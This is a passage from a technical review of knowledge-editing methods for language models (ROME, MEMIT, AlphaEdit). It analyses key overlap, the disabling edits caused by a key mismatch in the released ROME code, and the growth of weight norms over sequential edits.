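The heat maps, density plots and named pairs in the main text of Hu and colleagues' paper all come from the first layer. The main text reports p above 0.95 for Mayakovsky and Bukovsky in all three GPT-2 models and GPT-J, though the appendix lists some lower values. The table shows what share of an edit to the first subject also reaches the second.

| Edited subject → other subject | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
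|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayakovsky → Bukovsky | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Bukovsky → Mayakovsky | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Mac OS X 10.1 → Windows 8.1 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Windows 8.1 → Mac OS X 10.1 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Windows 2000 → Windows Server 2012 | 0.71 | 0.59 | at most 0.35 | at most 0.07 |

Multiplying a pair's values in the two directions gives the squared cosine of the angle between the whitened keys. When both values are 1.00, as in GPT-J, the whitened keys are identical. Hu and colleagues therefore predict that editing this layer to make French Mayakovsky's native language would also make it Bukovsky's. The formula implies that both value vectors would move by the same amount, but Hu and colleagues don't report making the edit.

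Editing methods also don't normally change that layer. MEMIT changes layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, and by then attention in earlier layers may have added information from the rest of the name. The appendix includes heat maps for later layers but doesn't identify any pairs in them, so the keys for Mayakovsky and Bukovsky may not overlap completely in the layers that are edited.

In GPT-J, some pairs overlap completely (1.00), and the next highest overlap is 0.13. One of the complete overlaps is trivial, because the sample contains two facts about the University of Washington. Just below the gap are Windows 2000 with the Honda S2000 sports car, and the video game *Final Fantasy X* with the Honda CBX motorcycle. The subjects in each pair have little in common except their last characters.

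In GPT-2 Small the values decline gradually, and the twentieth is still 0.61. Hu and colleagues take the contrast with GPT-J as evidence that larger models draw finer distinctions between facts, but a difference in architecture could also produce it. GPT-2's first MLP comes after an attention block, so the key for "Windows 2000" can reflect the word "Windows", whereas GPT-J's first MLP receives only the last token. It is fairer to compare GPT-2 models of different sizes, and their twentieth value does fall as size increases, from 0.61 to 0.53 to 0.35.

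Overlap also depends on the text around a subject. Yan and colleagues took 100 CounterFact records and placed 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt. In Llama 2, this reduced the whitened similarity between a subject's new key and its original one from 1 to between 0.2 and 0.9. Shuffling the tokens of the subject's name often reduced the similarity to the level of random keys. A table of p for one sentence per fact therefore describes overlap only in those sentences, and two subjects that barely overlap in one context may overlap more in another.

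### Does overlap predict damage?

Hu and colleagues never test whether editing does more damage to facts with a higher p. Their one editing experiment, the run of ROME edits on GPT-J, doesn't compare the unrelated facts by their overlap with the edits. They base their claim that superposition is the fundamental reason for failure on the formula, the measured overlaps and the general decline.

Later studies have compared overlap with damage, mostly measuring overlap by the cosine between unwhitened vectors instead of p. The clearest result comes from a small artificial system. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) trained transformers on about 40,000 made-up facts and gave some of the models a separate memory divided into 128 blocks. Each fact depended mainly on one block, which it shared with about 300 other facts. Niu then changed single facts by rewriting one row of weights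 in the relevant block.

Every edit worked on facts the model already knew with confidence, and only about 0.1% of randomly chosen unrelated facts changed. In a separate set of unrelated facts, about 1.5% changed. Facts in the same block as the edited one were much more exposed, and their risk rose with the cosine between their internal states and that of the edited fact:

| Cosine with the edited fact | Facts that changed |
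|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 21% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50% |

Larger writes also did more damage. Editing one row changed between 6% and 30% of the facts in the same block, depending on the training run. Editing all 320 rows changed 78% to 92% of them and didn't make the intended edit more reliable. With only 13 larger blocks, the damage to the separate set of unrelated facts rose from 1.5% to about 5%.

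The overlap explanation predicts this pattern, but the memory was built so that each fact would have an identifiable location, and the edits didn't use ROME's whitening. Niu does not claim that the result applies to models trained on ordinary text.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison for ordinary models in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*. They tested five editing methods, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B Instruct. For 1,000 pairs of facts per model, they measured the cosine similarity between the two facts' internal states before any edit. They then edited one fact and measured how much the model's output for the other changed.

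The two rankings agreed closely. Their Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.70 and 0.92 for every combination of model, method and measure of movement. Another predictor, based on how similar the two facts' training gradients are in direction, had correlations between 0.31 and 0.69.

These correlations are probably higher than they would be for random pairs. Baser and colleagues selected pairs to cover a wide range of output shifts under AlphaEdit, while most random pairs would presumably show small shifts that are hard to rank. Their collection also has 11,427 facts but only 6,140 subjects, so some of the largest shifts could come from pairs about the same subject, which have very similar internal states. A shift in the output also doesn't always change the answer.

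In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied one edit at a time to GPT-J with each of five methods. They then tested related facts, some of which should have changed with the edit and some of which should have stayed the same. On average, the model's answers went from right to wrong for about 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same. When they divided the edits into three equal groups by the average cosine between the edited key and the keys of these facts, the groups with closer keys lost more correct answers.

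A loss of 65% is far more than the four points of locality that GPT-J lost on CounterFact after a ROME edit. The choice of facts probably explains most of the gap, because the facts to preserve could include others about the edited subject, such as a person's nationality. Those facts can have the same key as the edited fact, in which case they receive the whole residual.

For the facts that should have changed, a moderate cosine worked best. Very close keys often made the results worse because the facts needed different value vectors. The clearest predictor of lost answers was how tightly the keys of the preserved facts clustered, which p for a single pair doesn't measure. Huang and colleagues describe all these patterns as correlations because they didn't vary the overlap themselves.

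Similar wording can also spread an edit. Rizwan and colleagues made edits with AlphaEdit, then prompted the model about other subjects, using either the same wording as the edit or very different wording. The model's top answer changed for 56.6% of the similarly worded prompts and for 49.3% of even the differently worded ones. Some of the effect may come from tokens outside the subject's name. The edited matrix acts on every token in a prompt, so any token's key can overlap with the edited key. Measurements taken only at the subject would miss this overlap.

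### When keys collide in a batch

When several edits are about one subject, p is 1 by construction, and MEMIT has trouble with them, as described in the previous section. Dong and colleagues found the same failure in other models. With 100 facts about John Smith in one batch, MEMIT succeeded on 27% of them in GPT-J and about 30% in two sizes of Qwen2.5. With a different subject for each fact, it succeeded on at least 99%. Fine-tuning, which doesn't assign each subject a key, did about as well with one subject as with many.

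They also varied the distance between keys while keeping the subject fixed. When prompts begin with the subject, as in "John Smith's father is", all facts about that subject share the same key. Putting the relation first, as in "The name of the father of John Smith is", changes the key. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the average distance between keys was 0 for subject-first prompts, about 10 for relation-first prompts, and about 26 for different subjects. Edits succeeded more often as the distance grew. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across existing facts because the subject and the facts stayed the same while the keys changed, although the wording changed too.

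The experiment explains why edits fail, but not why unrelated facts change. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, 98% of the unrelated answers stayed the same after the edits about John Smith, compared with 82% after edits to 100 different subjects. Dong and colleagues attribute the high figure to the failure of most of the edits, but that can't be the whole explanation, because MEMIT-Merge nearly doubled the success rate and still preserved 98%. A more likely reason is that 100 edits to one subject all write along a single key, whereas edits to 100 subjects write along 100 keys, which gives an unrelated fact more chances to overlap with at least one of them.

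### Noise from earlier and later edits

Cao and colleagues measured interference during sequential editing as noise, the extra change that other edits cause at an edited fact's key. They tracked average noise over up to 3,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B. As noise rose, the success rate fell slowly at first and then sharply. On Llama 3 8B, MEMIT produced too much noise to plot beside AlphaEdit, and after 3,000 edits the new object was never the model's top answer.

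The sharp drop would make sense if an answer switches only once its value vector shifts by more than a threshold amount, and many edits have similar thresholds. Those edits would then fail at around the same point.

But noise rises with the number of edits, so the curves alone can't show that noise causes the failures. DeltaEdit is a better test because it reduces noise without reducing the number of edits. On Llama 3 8B, it cut noise substantially, and the share of neighborhood prompts where the correct object was the top answer rose from 17.6% under AlphaEdit to 34.2%. On GPT-2 XL, it cut noise modestly, and edit success still rose from 85.9% to 93.8%. But the neighborhood score barely changed, from 53.2% to 53.3%, so reducing interference among edits doesn't always reduce damage to the surrounding facts.

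The noise measure also combines key overlap with residual length, which the overlap explanation requires us to separate. Noise rises when keys overlap more, but it also rises when residuals get longer and overlap stays the same.

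## Single edits that break the model

A single ROME edit can also break a model, before any interference between edits has built up. Gupta and colleagues discovered this in January 2024 while investigating sudden collapses in their long runs of ROME edits. They applied each edit that had triggered a collapse to an unedited model, and it broke that model too. They called these disabling edits. After a disabling edit, the model can't produce meaningful text, perform downstream tasks or accept further edits, although the edit itself succeeds. On average, disabling edits moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits (a normalized distance of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ compared with 8.2 × 10⁻⁷).

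Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, found the same problem independently. They used ROME to make each CounterFact edit to a separate copy of GPT-J, then measured the perplexity of every copy. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gives to the tokens of real text, so a higher value means worse predictions. Some edits made perplexity extremely high, and the 30 models with the highest perplexity did far worse than the original on three downstream tasks. In one example, GPT-J wrote nonsense and scored close to chance after an edit stating that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter.

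The usual measures, locality and generation entropy, can miss this kind of damage. Yang and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change the manufacturer of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. Perplexity rose to 6,275, and accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, fell to 55%. But the edit had a perfect locality score, and the model's generation entropy was 612, only slightly below normal. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University to Toronto, scored zero on locality, but perplexity stayed at 68 and PIQA accuracy at 71%.

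Disabling edits are also rare. In GPT-2 XL they make up about 77 of CounterFact's 21,919 facts, or one in 285, too few to have much effect on an average over thousands of single edits. They matter far more in a sequence, because one leaves the model broken for every edit that follows. At that rate, a random sequence of 100 facts has about a 30% chance of including one, and a sequence of 1,000 has a 97% chance. If the rate is similar in GPT-J, this would explain why the ROME runs of Gupta and colleagues collapsed anywhere between 100 and 1,000 edits.

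### Two keys in one formula

A mistake in the released ROME code caused the disabling edits. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) studied the method's objective and its code but found no reason for the huge updates. They then wrote their own implementation of the published formula, and the disabling edits disappeared. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to the key, which the released code computes in two different ways.

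ROME's formula uses the same key k throughout:

Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The mistake is visible in the copy of the code that belongs to EasyEdit, a widely used library of editing methods. One file, *compute u*, averages the subject's key over prompts with different text in front of them, then multiplies the average by C⁻¹. Another file, *compute v*, takes the key from the bare prompt, with nothing in front, and uses it for the residual and in the denominator. Writing k̄ for the averaged key and k₀ for the bare key, the code computes

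Δ = (v − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k₀)

The code also scales C⁻¹k̄ to length 1, but this cancels out because the vector appears both above and below the line.

With one key, the denominator is the squared length of the whitened key, so it is always positive. With two different keys, it is the dot product of the whitened keys, which is close to zero when they are nearly at right angles. Yang and colleagues compared the disabling edits with 1,000 other random edits from CounterFact. The denominators below are average absolute values, and the perplexities are the highest in each group.

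| Model | Denominator, disabling edits | Denominator, normal edits | Perplexity, disabling edits | Perplexity, normal edits | Perplexity, unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.04 | 9.60 | 26,084.66 | 74.32 | 68.77 |
| GPT-J | 0.04 | 12.78 | 25,909.24 | 50.77 | 49.04 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.01 | 2.63 | 10,574.76 | 36.68 | 33.18 |

The numerators differed much less. In GPT-2 XL, the disabling edits had numerators about twice as large as normal. Together with the smaller denominators, this makes the updates roughly 500 times as large, close to the factor of 400 that Gupta and colleagues measured. In Llama 2, the disabling edits had smaller numerators than the normal ones, so their larger updates came entirely from the smaller denominators.

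Perplexity can rise higher than the table shows. An appendix to the same paper lists 179,186 for GPT-2 XL, and *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports values up to tens of millions after ROME edits that collapse the model.

The mismatch also explains why a disabling edit still makes the intended change. When the update is multiplied by k₀, the same dot product appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels, so the edited matrix returns exactly v for the bare key, however small the denominator is. Efficacy tests normally use the bare prompt, so the edit passes them.

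With MEMIT, by contrast, a fact that had broken a model late in a run did not break it when Gupta and colleagues edited that fact first. They suggested that MEMIT is more robust because it spreads each edit over several layers. A simpler explanation is that MEMIT's denominator for a single fact, 1 + kᵀC₀⁻¹k, uses only one key and so can never fall below 1.

### How a small denominator affects everything else

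For the key kⱼ of any other fact, the released code shifts the output by

Δkⱼ = p × g × (v − Wk₀), where g = k̄ᵀC⁻¹k̄ / k̄ᵀC⁻¹k₀

Here p is the overlap coefficient between the averaged key and kⱼ, and g is the extra factor that the mismatch introduces. When the bare and averaged keys are similar, g is close to 1 and the overlap alone determines how far the edit spreads. For a disabling edit in GPT-2 XL, g is about 9.60/0.04 = 240, assuming that k̄ᵀC⁻¹k̄ has its usual size.

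Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, so the overlap between two random keys is typically about 1/80. A normal edit would add a little over 1% of its residual to the output for an unrelated key. A disabling edit would add or subtract about three times the residual. The matrix acts on every token, so multiples of this single vector dominate the layer's output for almost any text.

The edit was designed to make that vector promote the new object. This fits Gupta and Anumanchipalli's observation that collapsed models tend to repeat one word, most often the answer the edit inserted. In their example, a model continues a sentence about getting to a bay by repeating "Italy" and "Italian" many times.

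We can therefore learn little from such a collapse about how the model stores facts. The factor g multiplies every overlap equally, and even the chance overlap between random vectors is enough to cause the collapse, so a model that kept its facts as far apart as random directions would break too. Only keys at almost exactly 90 degrees to the averaged key, after whitening, would be unaffected.

The damage is also easy to undo in principle, because subtracting the update restores the original matrix. *One Mask to Rule Them All* describes a learned pruning mask, shared across edits, that reduced the perplexity of collapsed models by several orders of magnitude without changing the edited weights. This suggests that much of the models' ability survived the collapse.

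### Why the subject's position matters

The two keys are nearly at right angles only for certain prompts. In almost all the disabling edits for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. The few exceptions, all in GPT-J, have subjects like "Jackson Jackson".

These models process text from left to right, so the first token has no earlier context to draw on. In the bare prompt "China is located on the continent of", the key for "China" is therefore computed without context, but the averaged key comes mostly from texts where other words precede "China". A subject that appears later in the prompt has some context even in the bare prompt, and so does the last token of a name with several tokens.

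The first token in a prompt has an unusual key, whatever the word is. Yang and colleagues measured how far keys lie from their average in the layer of GPT-2 XL that ROME edits. The mean distance was 0.58 for first tokens and 13.9 for later ones, so different first tokens have nearly the same key. When they put random text in front of the disabling prompts, the subjects' keys moved into the normal range.

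First tokens may behave differently because they have no earlier context to draw on. In the encoder of T5-3B, where every token can draw on the tokens both before and after it, first tokens looked like any others, which supports this explanation. Position embeddings, the vectors that encode a token's position, explain only part of the effect. Giving the first token the second token's embedding reduced the average perplexity after disabling edits to GPT-2 XL from 19,878 to 1,398, still far above normal. The same change didn't help GPT-J or Llama 2.

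The edits that disable GPT-2 XL and GPT-J don't disable Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B. The tokenizers for the latter three models put a special start-of-text token before every input, so the subject is never the first token. When Yang and colleagues removed the start-of-text token, the same edits made all three models collapse, and Llama 2's average perplexity rose to 67,437.

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, tested the condition on three new edits to GPT-2 XL, using the version of ROME in EasyEdit:

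- "Sri Lanka is located to the south of" → "Australia" did no unusual damage. The subject comes first but has more than one token.
- "The capital of Germany is" → "Paris" did no unusual damage either. The subject is a single token but comes later in the prompt.
- "China is located on the continent of" → "Antarctica" broke the model. Perplexity rose about fiftyfold, and both the denominator and the size of the update were about three orders of magnitude outside their normal range.

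Benz and colleagues chose three facts that earlier studies hadn't analyzed, and all three behaved as the rule predicted, though three examples are too few to establish how reliable it is.

The same condition probably explains why neither group found disabling edits in zsRE. Gupta and Anumanchipalli listed several differences between the datasets that might be responsible, including whether the inserted facts are true and how long the new objects are. The most likely reason is zsRE's question format, because a question such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?" puts other words before the subject.

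### Repairing ROME

The repair is to use one key throughout, and Gupta and Anumanchipalli called the corrected version r-ROME. Over 5,000 single edits to GPT-2 XL, it scored 89.16 overall, compared with 89.32 for the original, so the correction barely changes the score where the bug rarely matters. In long sequences of edits to GPT-J, r-ROME's updates were orders of magnitude smaller than those of the original code. The model kept its general abilities with r-ROME, whereas with the original code its downstream performance collapsed immediately after a disabling edit. GPT-2 XL showed similar trends.

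Yang and colleagues' repair, C-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere. It stopped the collapses. Among the facts that had disabled GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity after an edit was 70.71, compared with 68.77 for the unedited model. But the edits themselves now mostly failed when tested with the bare prompt:

| Model | Efficacy of C-ROME on the disabling facts, bare prompt | Efficacy with text in front |
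|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5.19% | 100% |
| GPT-J | 30.59% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 18.65% | 91.27% |

This failure comes from the same near-zero dot product. C-ROME stores the new value vector at the averaged key k̄, and the fraction of the residual that reaches the bare key k₀ is k̄ᵀC⁻¹k₀ / k̄ᵀC⁻¹k̄, or 1/g. With g at 240, that is 0.4%. Adding text before the prompt brings the subject's key close to k̄, so the model produces the new fact again.

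The prefix restores efficacy better than it restores generalization. On the disabling facts, C-ROME with a prefix succeeded on 17% of paraphrases in GPT-2 XL and 33% in GPT-J. For ordinary facts, the figures were 42% and 50%. A user would also have to remember to put irrelevant text before some prompts.

Storing the fact at the bare key instead would make the edit work when the subject came first, but the edit might lose most of its effect when the same subject appeared mid-sentence. In GPT-2 XL, it might also affect other one-token subjects at the start of a prompt, because their keys are very similar. The model represents the same word so differently in the two positions that one edit to one key can't easily cover both.

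### A collapse reported in 2026

The original code remained in use after these repairs. In *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*, Akshat Gupta asked EasyEdit's maintainers to adopt the corrected version, r-ROME. They agreed to add it, but did so as a separate method. EasyEdit's *An Easy-to-use Knowledge Editing Framework for Large Language Models* lists both ROME and r-ROME, so a researcher who selects "ROME" doesn't get the corrected version.

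In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (August 2026), Singh reports that sequential ROME edits on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J reduced retention of earlier edits and locality to zero by the 25th edit. MEMIT kept perfect scores on GPT-J in the same test. Singh concludes that the instability comes from ROME rather than weight editing in general.

Singh ran the existing methods through EasyEdit and doesn't mention r-ROME, so the experiment almost certainly used the uncorrected version of ROME. EasyEdit fixed unspecified computational bugs in ROME and MEMIT in November 2024, according to its news page, which leaves some doubt. But Benz and colleagues got the typical first-token collapse from EasyEdit's ROME in 2026, which suggests that those fixes didn't remove the mismatch.

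Even so, the mismatch may not explain why Singh's models broke. If one fact in 285 produces a disabling edit, a random sequence of 25 edits has only about an 8% chance of containing one. In a separate test on GPT-2 XL that Singh describes as single edits, ROME succeeded on only 20% of 100 CounterFact facts and had a locality of zero, whereas Gupta and Anumanchipalli measured an efficacy above 99% for single edits to the same model with the original code. Rare disabling edits can't account for such a large difference, but weights carried over from one edit to the next might.

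The GPT-J result is harder to dismiss because ROME's single edits to that model succeeded 98.8% of the time in Singh's tests. Meng and colleagues had also seen ROME degrade on GPT-J, starting at 32 sequential edits. Running the same 25 edits with r-ROME would show how much of the collapse the bug causes. Without that comparison, Singh's result is evidence against the original ROME code but not against the formula.

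### Damage that remains after the repair

Some disabling edits still lack a full explanation. In Llama 2 7B with its start-of-text token in place, editing any one of 21 CounterFact facts broke the model, and in all of them the subject's name ends in a period. Editing the same facts did not break GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B. C-ROME prevented the collapse in Llama 2, so the mismatch between the two keys is involved here too. Yang and colleagues didn't investigate why a final period would cause this mismatch, because the cases are so rare.

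The facts that disable models under ROME also cause trouble for other methods when edited in sequence. In their earlier paper, Yang and colleagues collected these facts and edited them one after another with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and MEND, which trains a second network to predict weight changes. Almost every combination of method and model collapsed within a few dozen edits. ROME's key mismatch can't explain the collapses under the other methods, since fine-tuning and MEND don't use the formula and MEMIT's denominator can't approach zero.

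The corrected version of ROME, r-ROME, still damages models gradually. Gupta and Anumanchipalli say it allows large-scale sequential editing without loss of performance, but they also expect models to degrade gradually as edits accumulate, and they cite their own r-ROME run on GPT-J as an example. MEMIT, which has no disabling edits of this kind, eventually collapses too. When Gupta and colleagues ran a long series of MEMIT edits on GPT-J, the weights of the edited layers moved steadily away from their original values until the model collapsed, and then the distance jumped.

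## Why repeated edits enlarge the edited weights

Sequential edits make the edited weights larger. The usual measure of size is the norm of the matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, made 2,000 sequential edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with each of four methods: ROME, MEMIT, MEND and PMET, a refinement of MEMIT. The norm of the edited matrices rose under all four, and also when they fine-tuned only a few layers. It rose wherever the changed layers were in the network. In GPT-2 XL, for example, ROME changes layer 17, while MEND changes layers 45 to 47, at the end.

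In the follow-up, *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. MEMIT raised the norm of the edited matrices to more than ten times its original value. AlphaEdit doubled it, even though its objective penalizes large changes. The matrices in other layers kept their original norms because neither method changes them.

Gupta and colleagues found that the norm rose at every update, but it can also fall. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues inserted one fact at a time and recorded the norm after each. With versions of MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit that ignore earlier edits, the norm oscillated, especially in GPT-J, and sometimes dropped substantially from one edit to the next. Gupta and colleagues may have seen no drops because they edited in batches of 100 facts, which would average them out.

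### How one edit changes the norm

In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derived exactly what a single edit adds to the weight matrix W. They simplified ROME by replacing C with the identity matrix, which removes the whitening. If v_old = Wk is the value vector before the edit, v_new is the value vector the edit requires, and r = v_new − v_old is the residual, then the edit adds Δ = rkᵀ/‖k‖² to W.

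1. Expanding the square gives ‖W + Δ‖² = ‖W‖² + ‖Δ‖² + 2⟨W, Δ⟩, where ⟨W, Δ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries.
2. Δ is a column times a row, so ‖Δ‖² = ‖r‖²/‖k‖² and ⟨W, Δ⟩ = (r·Wk)/‖k‖² = (r·v_old)/‖k‖².
3. The last two terms of step 1 therefore add up to (‖r‖² + 2r·v_old)/‖k‖². Since v_new = v_old + r, this equals (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖².

The result is

‖W_n‖² = ‖W_{n−1}‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖²

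The edit replaces the matrix's output along k and does not change its output along any perpendicular direction. For a given key, the change in the matrix's squared norm therefore depends only on the lengths of the old and new value vectors. Suppose the key has length 10 and an edit replaces a value vector of length 3 with one of length 5. The squared norm rises by 16/100. If a later edit at the same key writes a vector of length 4, the squared norm falls by 9/100. The sudden drops that Liu and colleagues recorded probably come from edits like this, which replace an unusually long output with a shorter one.

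MEMIT stores only part of each edit. For a single fact in a single layer, the same equation holds if v_new is the value vector that the matrix returns after the edit, rather than the target vector.

With whitening, the equation holds exactly for WC^½ and the whitened key. If C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys, the squared norm of WC^½ is the average squared length of W's outputs for those keys. ROME uses whitening in practice, so the equation describes the size of typical outputs and only indirectly the size of the weights.

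Whitening makes each weight change larger. In the earlier two-dimensional example, C had diagonal entries 4 and 1 and the edited key was (2, 1). For a residual of length 1, the whitened edit adds a matrix with norm 0.56, compared with 0.45 without whitening. Whitening shifts ROME's edit toward seldom-used directions, which requires larger weights but reduces the typical change to ordinary outputs from 0.82 to 0.71.

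### The feedback loop

The recursion by itself allows any kind of growth, including none. Exponential growth requires a further condition, which is that v_new lengthens faster than v_old as the matrix grows. Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured both lengths at several points during sequential editing. The average squared length of each rose roughly in a straight line with the squared norm of the matrix, and the line for v_new was steeper. The lengths of the keys hardly changed. Write K for the average of 1/‖k‖², and s_new and s_old for the two slopes. On average,

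‖W_n‖² ≈ R‖W_{n−1}‖² + (R − 1)a, where R = 1 + K(s_new − s_old)

and a is a constant that depends on where the two lines start. Because s_new is larger than s_old, R is greater than 1. Each edit multiplies the squared norm by slightly more than 1, and the growth compounds.

v_old lengthens because it is the output of a matrix that is getting larger, but the line for v_new is steeper. The search for v_new starts from v_old and adds a correction. If the correction always had the same length and no preferred direction relative to v_old, it would add the same amount to the average squared length at every edit. The two slopes would then be equal, and there would be no loop. The corrections must therefore lengthen as the matrix grows.

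Liu, Zhu and colleagues observed this relationship but didn't derive it. A likely reason is that later layers rescale a token's vector to a standard length before using it. Once edited layers have made that vector longer, a correction of the old length changes its direction less, so the search has to find a longer correction to change the answer. MEMIT's limit on the correction's length wouldn't prevent this, because the limit is a fraction of the vector's length in the current model and grows as the vector does.

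The facts themselves do not seem to be why value vectors become several times longer late in a series of edits. In an unedited Llama 3 8B, new value vectors have a typical length of about 5.3. The typical length is 4.6 for a sample from the shortest tenth and 6.0 for one from the longest tenth, so no ordinary mix of facts could produce such a large increase.

If each edit multiplies the squared norm by 1.002, the norm itself grows by about 0.1% per edit. It doubles about every 700 edits, reaching about 2.7 times its original value after 1,000 edits and about 10 times after 2,300. The table compares this with two kinds of growth that start at the same rate but have no feedback. In one, every update has the same size and points in the same direction as the matrix. In the other, the updates have the same size but are unrelated to the matrix and to each other, so their squared norms add.

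| Edits | Norm with feedback | Norm with aligned updates | Norm with unrelated updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 2,300 | 10 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | about 22,000 | 11 | 4.6 |

The three curves are almost indistinguishable at first. By 10,000 edits they are very far apart, but a model that followed the feedback curve would have stopped working long before then.

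Liu, Zhu and colleagues support the exponential form with sequential MEMIT runs on Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, in which the logarithm of the norm grew almost linearly with the number of edits. However, they don't report fitting a straight line or a power law to the norm itself, so it isn't clear how much better the exponential fits. Their linear fits between the value vectors and the matrix are also limited evidence, because both quantities increase as edits accumulate and would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

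They also sorted 4,000 facts by the size of the update that MEMIT would make for each in the original model. After 300 edits, MEMIT's overall editing score was 51.5 when it made the largest updates first and 84.9 when it made the smallest first. This fits a feedback loop in which early large updates enlarge all the later ones. But the first 300 edits in the largest-first run were also the 300 largest, so the matrix would have grown more in that run even without feedback.

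Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested the loop more directly by breaking it. They rescaled each new value vector to τ, the typical length in the unedited model. This makes s_new zero, so R falls below 1 and the squared norm should settle near a fixed level instead of growing without limit. In practice, the norm stayed much closer to its original value, and the models remained usable for longer. The recursion already implies that shorter value vectors slow the growth, so the test confirms that the growth comes from the length of the value vectors but doesn't show why they lengthen.

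### Upper limits on growth

Liu and colleagues instead worked out how large the matrix could become in the worst case. They compared three ways of inserting facts one at a time with updates like MEMIT's:

- **Ignoring earlier edits.** Each update protects only the model's original associations. This is what happens when an editor simply runs MEMIT again and again.
- **Protecting earlier edits.** Each update also treats the keys of all previous edits as associations to preserve, as AlphaEdit does in sequential use.
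- **Matching the batch solution.** After each edit, the weights are exactly what a single batch containing all the edits so far would have produced.

The proofs assume that every key has length at most some constant C_k and every residual has length at most some constant C_r. They also assume that the keys cover every direction, so that every eigenvalue of the average of kkᵀ is at least some positive number α.

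When the editor ignores earlier edits, one update has norm ‖r‖ × ‖(K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹k‖/(1 + q), where K₀ holds the original keys and q = kᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹k. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ, the factor multiplying ‖r‖ is at most √q/((1 + q)√λ). The ratio √q/(1 + q) is largest at q = 1, where it equals 1/2 and MEMIT moves the fact exactly halfway to its target. If ‖r‖ is at most C_r, each edit therefore adds at most C_r/(2√λ) to the norm of the weights, and t edits add at most tC_r/(2√λ), a bound that grows linearly with t.

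When the editor protects earlier edits, each edit adds another kkᵀ to the matrix that the editor inverts. By edit t, this matrix is at least tα in every direction, so edit t can add at most C_rC_k/(tα) to the weights. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t is at most 1 + log t, the first t edits together can add at most (1 + log t) × C_rC_k/α, a bound that grows logarithmically.

The batch solution is W₀ + BA⁻¹, where B is the sum of rkᵀ over all edits and A is K₀K₀ᵀ plus the sum of kkᵀ. B grows at most linearly with the number of edits, and A grows at least linearly. The change in norm is therefore at most C_rC_k/α for any number of edits.

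Liu and colleagues showed that growth can follow these limits in an example where the matrix is a single number. Every key is 1, K₀K₀ᵀ is 1, and every residual is 1. The weight then increases by the following amounts:

| Edits | Ignoring earlier edits | Protecting earlier edits | Matching the batch solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 6.5 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 0.9999 |

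The example is extreme. An editor that ignores or protects earlier edits computes each residual from the current weights, so the residual stays at 1 only if every edit's target is one unit beyond the current output. Real edits have different keys and targets, and many of their changes would partly cancel.

Some methods trim each update before applying it, for instance by setting its smallest entries to zero. Trimming doesn't slow growth in the worst case, because it doesn't tighten the limits on the updates.

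Over 10,000 single edits, the measured norms followed the same order as the limits. They grew fastest when the editor ignored earlier edits and slowest when it matched the batch solution. Even in the slowest case, the norm in layer 4 of Qwen3 8B rose from 170 after 1,000 CounterFact edits to 212 after 10,000. Its growth slowed from 7 per thousand edits to 3, which is consistent with approaching a ceiling, but it hadn't leveled off. The norms of the other four edited layers grew by 4% to 12%.

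### Exponential or linear?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues predict that the edited weights grow exponentially when an editor runs MEMIT repeatedly and ignores earlier edits, while Liu and colleagues prove that they grow at most linearly. Both derivations are correct, but they make different assumptions about the residuals. The linear limit holds only if the residuals never exceed a fixed length. The exponential prediction assumes a feedback loop in which the corrections that make up the residuals lengthen as the matrix grows.

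We can see how much depends on this by changing the assumption in the proofs. Suppose a residual can be as long as c times the current norm of the matrix. For an editor that ignores earlier edits, the same steps now give

‖W_t‖ ≤ (1 + c/(2√λ)) × ‖W_{t−1}‖

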